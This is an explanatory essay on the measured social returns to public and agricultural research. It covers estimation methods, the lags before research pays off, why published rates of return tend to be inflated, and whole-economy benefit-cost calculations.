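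The third row supports the central estimate fairly well, but its precision much less. Without NASA, the data are consistent with returns from 62 to 400 percent. The data in the fourth row contain almost no information, and Fieldhouse and Mertens call that estimate unreliable. When they dropped five years at a time, the lowest elasticity was 0.06, which would still mean a return of about 100 percent. However, the result was only marginally significant without the late 1950s and early 1960s.

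Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied the moon programme by comparing places and industries with more and less NASA work. They found lasting growth in manufacturing output and jobs where the contracts went, but no lasting local gain in productivity. This does not contradict the national result, since useful knowledge may have spread across the country or come from universities that their comparison left out. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about an estimate that gets so much of its precision from NASA.

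The second row of the table concerns reverse causation. Fieldhouse and Mertens set aside some budget changes because of the motives behind them, but including those changes made almost no difference. Recessions and stimulus packages therefore probably don't explain the result. But classifying motives doesn't address a problem Clancy raises, which is that Congress may spend more when a technology looks ready to succeed. Sputnik frightened American politicians, but it also proved that satellites were possible. If budgets tend to follow such opportunities, the return to research in general is lower than the return Fieldhouse and Mertens measured. Share prices in high-tech industries should reflect some of the optimism about new technologies, though presumably not all of it.

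In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens also make a simpler comparison, plotting ten-year growth in the research stock against ten-year growth in productivity after allowing for earlier trends. The slope is 0.17, so the adjustments in their full method remove about a third of the apparent effect. It is hard to be sure that they remove enough, because 74 years of data contain only about five separate 15-year periods. Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that with so little data, the true margins of error may be wider than the ones they report.

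Fieldhouse and Mertens have also revised their own estimates. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave a range of 150 to 300 percent and attributed about a quarter of business productivity growth since the war to government research. The 2025 revision gives 140 to 210 percent and one fifth. Fieldhouse and Mertens do not explain why the range fell. The data may be part of the reason, because Clancy's account of the 2023 version mentions 218 large budget changes, while the revision has 257. Small changes in the estimated elasticity also have a large effect on the return, because the method divides the elasticity by 0.06. Both ranges are far above the cost of government borrowing, so the revision matters little for whether civilian research was worth funding, but it suggests that the return is more uncertain than a range of 140 to 210 percent implies.

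### A check through individual firms

Dyèvre (2024) studied the same question at the level of individual companies, with about 7,000 observations. He used patents to work out which government research was relevant to which firm. In years when the Energy Department is working on solar power, its patents are in the same class as a solar panel maker's, so a rise in energy research should help that firm more than it helps a drug company.

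Dyèvre found that a 1 percent increase in relevant government research spending raised a firm's productivity by about 0.024 percent after five years. This figure isn't directly comparable to the elasticity of 0.11, because it refers to yearly spending and the elasticity refers to the accumulated stock. If spending normally just replaces what wears out, spending 1 percent more for one year adds 0.16 percent to the stock, and doing so for five years adds 0.58 percent. With an elasticity of 0.11, productivity would rise by 0.018 percent in the first case and 0.064 percent in the second. Dyèvre's estimate falls between the two, so the studies agree on little more than the rough size of the effect.

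The agreement is useful because the two designs have different weaknesses. Dyèvre compared firms within the same year, so a national boom that lifted all of them would not bias his estimate. To limit reverse causation, he left out industries that depend heavily on government contracts, including defence and aerospace. This also excludes the firms that built the moon rockets. He also used differences in how readily patent examiners approve applications, which are largely luck for the applicant. His estimate could still be biased if agencies fund technologies that are about to succeed, and it misses benefits to firms whose patents have nothing in common with the government's.

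He also found that spillovers from public research were two to three times as large as those from private research. One likely reason is that basic research makes up 34% of federal civilian research spending, compared with 6% of private research spending. He estimates that falling federal research spending explains about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth since the war. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the share at a fifth to a quarter.

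## How long research takes to pay off

If the discount rate is 5 percent, a benefit worth $10 when it arrives is worth about $4.40 today if it takes 17 years, and about 90 cents if it takes 50. An economist who gets the delay wrong will therefore get the return wrong, even with perfect figures for costs and benefits. (Research meant to prevent a catastrophe may be worth nothing at all if it comes too late.)

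The delay is hard to measure because research has no obvious start or finish. Hybrid corn took 32 years, measured from Shull's idea in 1908 to 1940, when nearly all of Iowa's corn was hybrid. It took under 15 years, measured from Jones's cheaper seed in 1918 to the first good hybrids in the early 1930s.

### Asking firms

For his 1991 survey, Mansfield asked research executives at large American manufacturers about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. They said that about 11 percent of the products and 9 percent of the processes would have been impossible, or delayed by at least a year, without academic research from the previous 15 years. For products, the share was 27 percent in the drug industry and 1 percent in oil. On average, 7 years passed between the academic finding and the first sale or use.

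Mansfield's estimate of a seven-year lag is probably close to a minimum. He measured from the research finding rather than from the grant that paid for it, and if a product needed several findings, he measured from the last one. His end point was the product's first sale, before most customers had bought it. He also excluded research more than 15 years old, though this may matter less, since an earlier study by Gellman Associates had no such limit and found a lag of 7.2 years.

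Mansfield then used the delay to estimate a social return to academic research, which he believed nobody had done before. He imagined that the world's universities stopped doing research. The firms thought that the new products would then have arrived at least 9 years later on average, and he assumed 8. A year of research costing $C$ therefore buys eight years of benefits, each worth $X$, starting in year 7:

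$$C = X\left[\frac{1}{(1+i)^7} + \frac{1}{(1+i)^8} + \dots + \frac{1}{(1+i)^{14}}\right]$$

To estimate $X$, he added up the firms' savings and profits from these innovations and doubled the American total to cover the rest of the world. Based on case studies of about 40 products, he also assumed that a new product's users gained eight times as much as its maker. The internal rate of return, $i$, was 28 percent. The rate depends heavily on the eight-to-one ratio, and would be 10 percent if users gained nothing. It depends less on the assumed 8 years, since the same equation gives about 20 percent with 3 years.

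Mansfield called his estimate "at best a very crude beginning". He left out small firms, most industries and all older science, so the true figure could well be higher. His estimate is also an average return, not a marginal one, because he compared existing academic research with none at all.

In his equation, a return of 28 percent implies that each dollar of research brings benefits of $1.43 a year for eight years. The table shows how the return changes if the same benefits start earlier or later.

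| Benefits start in | Internal rate of return | Benefit-cost ratio at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 143 percent | 9.2 |
| Year 7 (Mansfield's assumption) | 28 percent | 6.9 |
| Year 17 | 13 percent | 4.2 |

If benefits start in year 7 instead of year 1, the internal rate of return falls by four fifths, but the benefit-cost ratio falls by only a quarter. A very high internal rate of return may therefore reflect little more than the economist's assumption of a short delay.

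### Following citations and productivity

Executives can forget where an idea came from, but patents must cite the earlier work they build on, including scientific papers. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) used these citations to connect papers and patents in one large network (Kellogg Insight). A patent that cites a paper is one step from science. A patent that cites no papers, but cites a patent one step from science, is two steps away, and so on (Clancy).

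*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) reports that, across all American patents, the average gap between a patent application and the papers it cited directly was 6 years. Even research several steps from any patent began to contribute within 20 years. The paper tries delays of up to 20 years in its own estimate for the whole economy. These gaps run only from publication to patent application, so they leave out the years of research before publication, the years of development and sales after the patent, and anything that nobody patented.

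Adams (1990), in *Fundamental stocks of knowledge and productivity growth*, used regressions to look for the effect of academic research on productivity in the industries that draw on it. Jones and Summers report that he found a delay of about 20 years. This is compatible with Mansfield's 7 years, since an industry's productivity rises noticeably only once many firms have adopted an innovation. The figure is rough, though, because his American data ran from 1949 to 1983, less than two 20-year periods.

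Delays are much shorter for firms' own research, most of which goes into developing particular products. Jones and Summers think a delay of 3 to 6 years from spending to peak sales is reasonable.

### Decades of effects on farms

Agricultural economists have the longest spending records and have found some of the longest delays. Alston, Craig and Pardey (1998), in *Dynamics in the Creation and Depreciation of Knowledge*, compared American farm productivity from 1949 to 1991 with public research spending back to 1890. In the model they preferred, research began to affect productivity after 4 years and continued until year 50. The effect peaked around year 5 and again around year 30. Extension and applied research might explain the early peak and basic research the later one, but they warned that this explanation could read too much into the curve.

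The effect eventually fades because farmers stop using the knowledge, for example when pests adapt to a spray or a better variety comes along. But knowledge does not wear out like a tractor, and some of it, such as the wheel, stays in use for thousands of years. *Research Lags Revisited*, a later paper on American farming, argues that many researchers still underestimate these delays. The American government writes off research at 16 percent a year, which leaves only 3 percent of the value of a year's research after 20 years. The farm results suggest this is too fast, at least for agriculture.

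### How a short lag inflates the return

A regression can attribute extra output only to the research the economist includes in it. Suppose a state spends $100 million a year on farm research, and each dollar really adds 10 cents a year to output from year 11 to year 40. Once the programme has run for 40 years, the state produces $300 million a year more than an otherwise identical state that does no research. The internal rate of return is 4.7 percent.

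If an economist assumes that research produces benefits for only 20 years, the regression will attribute the whole $300 million to the last 20 budgets, at 15 cents a year for each dollar. The estimated return then rises to 13.9 percent, because the estimated yearly benefit is too large and starts too soon. The estimate also omits the benefits after year 20, but at high rates of return such distant benefits have very little effect.

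Real budgets cause the same problem because they change slowly. A government that spent heavily on research in 1980 had usually spent heavily in 1960 too, so the recent budgets can stand in for the older ones. Alston and colleagues showed how much this matters by trying different lags on the same American data:

| Research that could affect productivity | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 years old | 22.5 percent |
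| Up to 30 years old | 8.1 percent |
| Up to 35 years old | 6.5 percent |
| 4 to 50 years old, with a more flexible curve (preferred) | 6.8 percent |

The shape of the curve can affect the estimated return even more than its length. Some influential studies assumed that the effect of research rises for seven years, stays level for six and then declines for twenty. That shape gave a return of 47.8 percent on the same data, although it fitted the data worse than the preferred curve.

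Comparisons across studies give less clear results. In a preliminary tally by Alston and colleagues, the average return was 78 percent in studies with lags of up to 15 years, 62 percent with lags of 15 to 30 years, and 120 percent with longer lags. The last figure falls to about 60 percent without seven very high estimates, all of which assumed that the effect of research rises, levels off and then declines. The studies also covered different countries and kinds of research, so they are weaker evidence than the test on a single set of data.

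The 6.8 percent is uncertain, since Alston's later study of 48 states estimated a return of 22.7 percent with an equally long lag. A long lag does not always mean a low return. But a high return from a regression with a short lag should carry little weight unless the economist has also tested longer lags.

### Where the 17 years in medicine comes from

Medical researchers often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) traced the figure to several studies that measured different things. One added up estimates for each stage from original research to use. Another started with papers on the care of newborn babies and followed citations back through four generations of research, which spanned 13 to 21 years. A third gave 17 years as the upper limit for the time from discovering a drug to selling it.

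The estimates may agree by coincidence, or because citation indexes and memories go back only so far, which limits how long a delay anyone can find. The first estimate also widens from 17 years to between 17 and 23 if we allow for one of its stages having taken anywhere from 6 to 13 years.

Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research but could compare few of them, because the researchers had chosen such different start and end points. Only one study measured the delay up to use in practice.

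| Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a paper | A British clinical guideline cites it | Median 8, range 0 to 49 |
| Chemists make a drug | American regulators approve it | About 11.5 |
| Researchers first describe a treatment | A very highly cited study of it appears | Median 24, middle half 14 to 44 |
| Scientists do the research that makes a drug possible | The drug goes on sale | Mean 28, range 11 to 67 |

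An economist who assumes a 17-year delay may be using a figure that has little to do with the benefit being measured. In a British study of heart research, the health gains represented a return of 9 percent a year with a 17-year delay, 13 percent with a 10-year delay and 6 percent with a 25-year delay.

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, broke the delay into stages. They followed seven treatments and health policies from the first definite idea to test until widespread use in Britain. Since stages often overlap, they counted each one only until the next began. The total ranged from 18 to 49 years. The table shows four of the cases.

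| Years from one stage to the next | Amlodipine, a heart drug | Olanzapine, an antipsychotic | Screening for swollen abdominal arteries | Talking therapy for depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea to first research in people | 3 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| First research in people to large trials | 3 | 7 | 6 | counted in next row |
| Large trials to first review of the evidence | 10 | 5 | 14 | 12 |
| Review to first official policy | 7 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
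| Policy to widespread use | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 23 | 20 | 26 | 49 |

Seven cases are too few for a reliable average, and some of the dates are estimates. Part of the delay is also specific to the period, because the British body that issues treatment guidelines did not exist until 1999 and could not act on earlier evidence until then. Still, the length of each stage is more useful than the total to anyone trying to shorten the delay. The therapy was delayed by 15 years before research in people began and by another 10 after the government had adopted it, for different reasons.

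### Which delays can money shorten?

The last 10 years of the therapy's delay were partly due to a shortage of trained therapists, which the British government eventually reduced by paying to train more. Money can also shorten waits for grants, ethical approval and official decisions.

Time spent on testing is harder to cut safely. Screening finds some swollen arteries that would never have burst, and surgeons may then perform a dangerous and unnecessary operation. It took a large trial to find out whether screening did more good than harm. Doctors can also adopt a treatment too quickly. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors widely gave heart-attack patients preventive lidocaine for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

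Other delays occur because one discovery has to come before another. More money in 1910 might not have brought hybrid corn to market, because nobody yet knew how to produce the seed cheaply. A larger budget may lead to such a discovery sooner, but nobody can plan when it will happen.

Covid-19 vaccines are a good test of how much money and policy can speed up research. Vaccines often take more than 10 years to develop, and about 90 percent of candidates fail. In June 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine had been approved, Hanney, Wooding and colleagues asked in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* whether getting from research to application could take 17 months instead of 17 years. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January.

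Hanney and colleagues describe how developers were saving time. Governments and charities provided large sums so that developers could start the next stage before they knew whether the previous one had worked. Some continued animal studies while the first human trials were under way, and planners wanted factories ready before the trials ended. Scientists shared results on conference calls without waiting to publish them, and regulators prepared to make quick decisions. One Australian laboratory took a couple of months to do animal work that normally takes one or two years.

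Some of the work behind the vaccines came before those 11 months. The University of Oxford's team had already worked on a vaccine against MERS, a related coronavirus, and had built a method it could adapt to a new disease. Counting from that work makes the delay several years longer. Conditions in 2020 were also unusual. Many laboratories had shut, so vaccine work took fewer resources from other research than it normally would. The virus was also spreading so fast that trials soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups, whereas researchers testing a treatment for a slow disease have to wait for the disease to progress.

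The pandemic therefore shows that funders can greatly shorten testing, approval and manufacture when the basic discoveries have already been made. Few other projects would justify the expense. At a 5 percent discount rate, getting an ordinary benefit one year sooner makes it worth only 5 percent more, and that gain would rarely pay for a factory that might never be used.

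## Why published rates of return are probably too high

Economists have published several thousand estimates of the return to farm research, and most are very high. One reason is the measure used, the internal rate of return, which people tend to misread as the interest rate on a savings account. Many studies also overstate the benefits or leave out some of the costs, and changing the measure doesn't correct those errors.

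### What 1,821 estimates have in common

*Research returns redux* (Alston, Marra and colleagues, 2000) collected 1,821 estimates from 289 studies of farm research. Earlier reviewers had mostly drawn on the same small selection of studies, which gave the impression that returns usually fell between 40 and 60 percent a year. The estimates in the full collection varied much more, and the highest was 724,323 percent. Dropping outliers and estimates with missing information left 1,128, with a mean of 65 percent and a median of 42 percent. The mean is higher because a minority of huge estimates pulls it up.

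They then ran a regression to find out how each feature of a study affected its result, with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the study | Difference in the estimated return, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Covers a research programme, not a single project | 41 lower |
| Covers a whole research institution, not a single project | 69 lower |
| Looks back at past research instead of forecasting | 18 higher |
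| Covers advice to farmers as well as research | 34 lower |
| Ignores inflation, with benefits that include the 1970s | 25 higher |
| Each extra year before benefits begin | 4.6 lower |
| Uses a lag of under 15 years in a statistical study | 27 higher |
| Assesses the authors' own institution | 22 lower |
| Appeared in a refereed journal | 16 lower |
| Reported only a benefit-cost ratio | 163 higher |

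(For short lags, Alston and colleagues give a figure of 38, but another term in their equation offsets about 12 points of it.)

The gap between single projects and whole programmes could be explained if evaluators tend to pick successful projects. The last row is an artifact of how the economists converted 65 estimates for which they had only a benefit-cost ratio. They multiplied each ratio by the interest rate, as Griliches did to get 700 percent for hybrid corn. The converted estimates averaged 193 percent, and excluding them lowers the overall mean from 65 percent to 57 percent.

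The regression explains only about a third of the variation between estimates. It also treats estimates from the same study as independent, although the average study supplied more than six, so the differences in the table are less certain than the published margins of error imply. Still, several of these differences are about as large as the median return. An economist's choice of what to evaluate, and how, can apparently affect the estimated return as much as the research's actual return does.

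### What 50 percent a year would mean

A project that costs one dollar and returns 50 cents a year for 30 years has an internal rate of return of almost exactly 50 percent and pays out $15 in total.

If a savings account paid 50 percent a year and the saver withdrew nothing, one dollar would grow to about $192,000 over the same 30 years.

The benefits of research do not grow like this, because they go to farmers and shoppers, who have nowhere to invest them at 50 percent. Suppose they can earn 10 percent. If they invest every 50 cents as it arrives, after 30 years they will have

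$$0.50 \times \frac{1.1^{30} - 1}{0.1} = \$82.25$$

A dollar that becomes $82.25 in 30 years has grown by 15.8 percent a year, which is the modified internal rate of return. At a 10 percent discount rate, the same payments are worth $4.71 today, so the benefit-cost ratio is 4.7. With a single interest rate $r$ and a period of $n$ years, each measure follows from the other:

$$1 + \text{modified rate} = (1 + r) \times (\text{benefit-cost ratio})^{1/n}$$

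A project that only just covers its cost therefore has a modified rate of 10 percent, not zero, so the 15.8 percent is less impressive than it sounds. The modified rate also changes very little when benefits change, as the table shows.

| Yearly benefit per dollar, for 30 years | Internal rate of return | Modified rate at 10 percent | Benefit-cost ratio at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 50 percent | 15.8 percent | 4.7 |
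| 25 cents | 25 percent | 13.2 percent | 2.4 |
| 10.6 cents | 10 percent | 10 percent | 1.0 |

An economist who mistakenly estimated the benefits at twice their true value would raise the modified rate by only 2 or 3 percentage points. The same mistake would double the benefit-cost ratio, where it would be much easier to notice.

### Converting the published estimates

In *Re-examining the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural Research*, Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2014) applied the modified rate to 2,242 evaluations, and the median return fell from 39 percent to 9.8 percent. They had noticed that growth in public spending on farm research was slowing in many countries despite the high reported returns. Officials may not have believed the figures, though tight budgets could also explain the slowdown.

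The same economists later studied a larger collection of 492 studies in *Recalibrating the Reported Returns to Agricultural R&D* (Rao, Hurley and Pardey, 2019). The median of all 2,627 internal rates of return in the collection was 37.5 percent. They could convert 2,126 of these into modified rates and benefit-cost ratios. With a 10 percent discount rate and a 30-year period, the median modified rate was 16.4 percent and the median benefit-cost ratio was 5.4.

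| Discount rate | Median benefit-cost ratio | Middle half of the ratios | Median modified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 8.2 | 3.7 to 20.0 | 12.6 percent |
| 10 percent | 5.4 | 2.9 to 13.5 | 16.4 percent |
| 15 percent | 3.9 | 2.3 to 9.8 | 20.3 percent |
| 20 percent | 3.1 | 1.8 to 7.3 | 24.6 percent |

A higher discount rate lowers the benefit-cost ratio but raises the modified rate, because it also means that farmers and shoppers earn more on the benefits they reinvest. Differences in the assumed discount rate may also explain some of the gap between the two medians of 9.8 and 16.4 percent, so the later figure is not evidence that research had become more productive.

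The conversion involves a lot of guesswork, because few studies publish their costs and benefits year by year. In *Recalibrating the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural R&D*, Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2012) assumed that costs and benefits both rise, level off and then fall, and searched for the curves that best fitted a study's published internal rate of return and benefit-cost ratio. In the later work, only 412 evaluations reported everything this method needs, so the economists used a regression on those to predict results for the other 1,714.

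The median seems fairly reliable, since five kinds of regression put it between about 5 and 6.4. Predictions for individual projects are unreliable, because some projects have a predicted ratio of zero. Every project had an internal rate of return of at least 7.4 percent, so its ratio should be above 1 at a 5 percent discount rate.

The choice of measure also affects which research looks best. Among the 412 evaluations, switching from the internal rate of return to a benefit-cost ratio at a 10 percent discount rate commonly moved a project by more than 100 places in the ranking. Rice research had the highest median internal rate of any crop, but maize had the highest median ratio. Research in Latin America ranked above research in sub-Saharan Africa by internal rate but below it by ratio. A funder choosing between crops or regions could therefore make a different decision just by switching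 measures.

### Does the internal rate assume reinvestment?

The case for the modified rate depends on the claim that the internal rate assumes people reinvest their benefits at the same high return. Oehmke (2017), in *Re-Examining the Reported Rates of Return to Food and Agricultural Research*, argued that the internal rate makes no such assumption, and that any decision to reinvest belongs in the description of the project.

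He is right about the arithmetic. The internal rate of return depends only on the costs and benefits in each year, not on what shoppers do with the money they save on bread. If a saver puts a dollar into an account that pays 50 percent and withdraws the 50 cents of interest every year, the account still pays 50 percent, whether the saver invests the withdrawals or spends them.

Hurley, Rao and Pardey (2017), in a reply under the same title, kept their recommendation. They pointed out that the internal rate was 2.5 to 5 times the modified rate under a wide range of assumptions. Oehmke had also listed useful properties that he thought the modified rate lacked. They answered that it did not inherently lack some of these properties, and that they did not consider the others desirable. Some of Oehmke's criticisms apply only when an economist uses different interest rates for costs and benefits.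 Rao, Hurley and Pardey (2017) acknowledge this in *Recalibrating the Reported Returns to Agricultural R&D* and avoid those criticisms by using a single rate.

The reinvestment assumption does matter when someone compares an internal rate of return with the return on money that stays invested. Rao and colleagues recall presentations in which distinguished economists and government officials compared the return on research with the return on their own retirement accounts. A retirement account pays out nothing for decades and compounds the whole time, so the modified rate is the better measure for that comparison.

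But the dispute is about how to describe a project's return, not whether the project was worth funding. For an ordinary project, with costs early and benefits later, if the internal rate is above the discount rate, the modified rate is always above it too, and the benefit-cost ratio is above 1. Replacing 37.5 percent with 16.4 percent prevents a misleading comparison but doesn't correct any mistakes in the costs and benefits.

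### Credit for other people's research

Probably the largest of those mistakes is to credit one research budget with the results of several. Suppose three laboratories each spend $2 million on the same new wheat, which brings benefits of $30 million, and all three are needed for it to succeed. Each can truthfully report a benefit-cost ratio of 15, since the country would have had no new wheat without its $2 million. But the country spent $6 million in total, so the actual ratio is 5. A ministry that added up the three reports would count the same $30 million three times and get $90 million of benefits.

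Alston and Pardey (2001), in *Attribution and other problems in assessing the returns to agricultural R&D*, describe a real case with unusually good data. American breeders crossed their own wheats with those of the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT), a research institute in Mexico. Without the new varieties that farmers adopted after 1970, American wheat yields would have been 33 percent lower in 1993. The gains from 1970 to 1993 were worth about $43 billion.

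The economists knew the pedigree of every important variety and its yields at many test sites. They still had to decide how to divide the credit between the breeder of the latest variety and the breeders of its parents and grandparents, so they tried several rules. The rule that gave the most credit to recent American work credited CIMMYT with $3.6 billion, at least 49 times what the American government had contributed to CIMMYT's wheat breeding. Under other rules, the ratio was as high as 199.

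Even the ratio of 49 overstates the return on the American contribution, because other donors helped pay for CIMMYT. It also leaves out what American wheat exporters lost when farmers abroad adopted the same varieties and the world price fell.

Statistical studies can make the same mistake even when nobody has chosen a rule, for example by crediting public budgets with the effects of company research, schooling or better machines. Alston and Pardey also note that studies that ignore research done in other states overstate what a state's own research achieved for that state, but leave out the benefits it brought to other states.

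It is hard to tell how much this raises the typical estimate. In the collection by Alston, Marra and colleagues, 88 percent of studies did not account for research crossing borders. Returns in the few that did were not clearly different from the rest, but there may be too few of these studies, or their methods may vary too much, to show a difference. The fourfold range for wheat is better evidence of how large the error can be, but it comes from a single case.

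### Costs that studies leave out

Taxes fund most public research, and a dollar of tax costs society more than a dollar because taxes discourage people from working, investing and buying things. Economists call the extra cost the excess burden of taxation. If it is 25 cents per dollar, a benefit-cost ratio of 5.4 falls to 4.3, and the project with a 50 percent internal rate of return falls to 40 percent.

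Only 26 of the 1,128 estimates in the regression allowed for this cost. They were 9 percentage points higher than the others, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Adding a cost cannot raise a project's return, so the 26 estimates presumably came from research with unusually high returns.

Studies of particular programmes also tend to leave out part of the overheads, such as administration or the basic research that a project relied on. If a study records only three quarters of the true cost, its benefit-cost ratio is a third too high.

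A study that omits the cost of extension (advice to farmers) is likely to overstate the return on research, because extension's effect on the harvest is hard to separate out. Studies that counted only research costs had an average return of 80 percent, compared with 47 percent for studies of research and extension together. Some of this difference may not be error, since the studies covered different programmes.

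Some costs do not appear in any budget. If a new crop needs more irrigation, farmers may use up groundwater they do not pay for, and measured productivity will rise even as the water runs out. Conversely, productivity statistics understate the benefits of research that saves water or reduces pollution.

### Evaluators and unpublished results

Alston and colleagues found that institutions evaluating their own research reported rates of return 22 percentage points lower than independent evaluators did, despite having a reason to exaggerate. The institutions may have had better information, and they may also have kept their estimates low so that people would believe them. The review retells a story about James Wilson, the American Secretary of Agriculture in the early 1900s, whose officials calculated that each dollar of the department's research added nearly $1,000 a year to the nation's wealth.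 Wilson told them to "cut it down to $500", the most he thought Congress or the public would believe.

Other results in the same regression are more consistent with bias. Authors who worked for governments reported returns 15 points higher than university authors and 61 points higher than private-sector authors, though the private-sector group supplied at most 35 estimates. Overall, it is unclear whether evaluators with a stake in the result inflate returns. Alston and Pardey suggest that an institution defending its budget has little use for an unfavourable result or an unbelievably high one. If so, self-interest would raise low estimates and lower very high ones, moving both toward the usual figure.

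Publication bias can also inflate published returns, even if researchers are honest about the results they publish. Suppose the true return is 10 percent. An estimate from a small study with a standard error of 10 points is statistically significant only if it is about 20 percent or more. If researchers publish only the significant results, every published estimate from these small studies will be about double the true return or more. A large study with a standard error of 2 points can produce a significant estimate at the true 10 percent. Economists therefore check whether less precise studies have higher estimated returns.

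In *R&D and productivity in OECD firms and industries*, Ugur, Trushin and colleagues made this check on 1,253 estimates from 65 studies of companies and industries in rich countries. They found substantial bias in estimates of companies' rates of return, moderate bias in those for whole industries, and no clear bias in the elasticities. Imprecise studies can also report higher returns for reasons other than bias, for instance if small samples tend to come from industries where research pays unusually well.

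After the correction for publication bias, the average private return was 14 percent a year before depreciation. Most of the studies assume research loses 15 percent of its value each year, so a company's research would on average lose money. Ugur and colleagues doubt this, and think the estimates also suffer from a serious downward bias. Many of the studies compare research spending with output growth in the same year, before most of the research can have paid off. Publication bias raises the estimates and this timing problem lowers them, so correcting only one can make the result less accurate.

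It is unclear how far this carries over to farm research. The check requires a standard error for each estimate, and calculations like the one for hybrid corn don't have one. In the farm collection, estimates in refereed journals averaged 74 percent and the rest averaged 59 percent, but the refereed estimates were lower once the regression held other features constant.

### Benefits that studies miss

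Some errors make returns look too low. For example, much farm research only prevents losses. If a fungus would have cut the wheat harvest by 10 percent and breeders produce a resistant variety in time, yields stay where they were, and a study of productivity growth finds no benefit. Alston and Pardey mention this maintenance research, along with work on food safety and disease prevention, and discoveries that turn out to be useful outside farming. They suspect, without having calculated it, that overestimates are more common.

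People who think true returns are higher than measured ones most often cite spillovers. *What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?* (Ugur, Awaworyi Churchill and Luong, 2019) pooled 983 estimates of how much research done by others raises productivity. The average effect was positive but smaller than earlier reviewers had claimed, and usually smaller than the effect of a firm's, industry's or country's own research. More than two thirds of the estimates came from studies with too little data to detect an effect reliably. In the studies with enough data, the average effect was too small to matter in practice.

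In rich countries, however, the economists found large spillovers once they allowed for differences in the quality of study design. This is compatible with Bloom and colleagues' finding that the social return to American companies' research is at least twice the private return. Unmeasured spillovers could therefore offset some of the overestimation in a country like the United States, but the average across all countries does not justify assuming that they offset most of it.

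### How large would the errors have to be?

Nobody has added up all these errors, and many of them overlap. It is easier to ask how large they would have to be before farm research stopped looking worthwhile. Suppose research produced only half the benefits that studies attribute to it, and each dollar recorded as a cost really cost society $1.25. The median benefit-cost ratio falls from 5.4 to 2.2. If research produced only a quarter of those benefits, which is not absurd given the fourfold range for wheat, the ratio falls further, to 1.1. The median programme would then barely cover its cost at a 10 percent discount rate, although at 5 percent it would still return about $1.60 per dollar.

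Comparisons between kinds of research are much less reliable. The median ratio is 8.3 for maize and 4.4 for roots and tubers, a gap small enough that differences in how evaluators divided the credit could easily explain all of it.

These medians also cover only research that someone chose to evaluate, which may have done better than the rest. The rough check in the study of 48 American states avoids this problem because it covers all public spending on farm research. Its upper ratio was 25.6, so the research failed to cover its cost only if it caused less than about 4 percent of the growth in farm productivity, or 5 percent if each dollar of tax cost society $1.25.

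## Whole-economy calculations and the return to the next dollar

The rough check on farm research divided the value of productivity growth by public research spending. Jones and Summers made a similar calculation for the whole American economy, comparing all its growth with all its public and private research spending.

### Stopping research for a year

A hypothetical country earns $1,000 billion a year and spends 2.7 percent of it, the American average, on research. It stops all research for one year, then does the same projects it would have done, a year late.

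The pause saves $27 billion. But productivity stands still for that year, and since every later discovery also comes a year late, the country never catches up. American income per person has grown by about 1.8 percent a year over the long run, so the country is about 1.8 percent poorer in every later year than it would have been. At a 5 percent discount rate, losing $18 billion a year forever is equivalent to losing $360 billion today. Dividing that by the $27 billion gives a benefit-cost ratio of 13.3. In symbols,

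$$\text{benefit-cost ratio} = \frac{g/r}{x/y} = \frac{0.018/0.05}{0.027} = 13.3$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of income per person, $r$ is the discount rate, $x$ is research spending and $y$ is income.

This arithmetic leaves out growth in the country's income, which makes 1.8 percent of it a larger sum each year. With growth included, the loss is worth $563 billion. But research budgets grow too, so doing each year's projects a year late saves a little money every year. This raises the total saving to $42 billion, and the ratio is still 13.3.

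At a discount rate of 3.5 percent the ratio is 19.0, and at 7 percent it is 9.5. Because the benefits start at once and never change, the internal rate of return is $18 billion divided by $27 billion, or 67 percent.

The method handles several problems that trouble other studies. It counts failed and duplicated projects as part of the cost. When one company takes customers from another, the gain and the loss cancel out in national income. Basic research gets credit for whatever it eventually leads to, in any industry. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that research causes all growth and does so immediately.

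### Delays and machinery

Jones and Summers then dropped the assumption that benefits arrive immediately, and discounted them for a delay. They estimated an average delay of 6.5 years, using 3 years for product development, 6 for applied research and 20 for basic research, weighted by the country's spending on each.

They also considered the cost of machinery. Incomes grow partly because workers get more and better equipment. If new ideas are useful without new equipment, research should be credited only with the growth that equipment does not explain, which is about two thirds of the total. But many ideas, such as a better design for a computer chip, are useless until somebody builds them into a machine. In that case, all of the growth counts as a benefit, and the cost of the machines has to be added to the cost of the research.

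| Assumption | Benefit-cost ratio | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|
| All growth comes from research, at once | 13.3 | 67 percent |
| Benefits start after 6.5 years | 9.6 | 20 percent |
| Benefits start after 20 years | 4.9 | 11 percent |
| Research gets credit for two thirds of growth | 8.9 | 44 percent |
| Costs include private net investment, 4.0 percent of income | 5.3 | 27 percent |
| Costs include all the equipment needed to keep pace with growth, 6.3 percent of income | 4.0 | 20 percent |

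The last two ratios are returns on research and equipment together, so they are not really estimates of the return on research.

The figure of 4.9 for a 20-year delay mixes two values of the discount rate $r$. A delay matters less in a growing economy, because the benefit applies to a larger income when it arrives. The right rate for the delay is therefore $r - g$, which is 3.2 percent if $r$ is 5 percent. Jones and Summers used 5 percent for the delay, which implies that $r$ is 6.8 percent, but kept the ratio of 13.3 they calculated with an $r$ of 5 percent. The ratio after the delay is 7.0 if $r$ is 5 percent throughout and 3.6 if it is 6.8 percent throughout.

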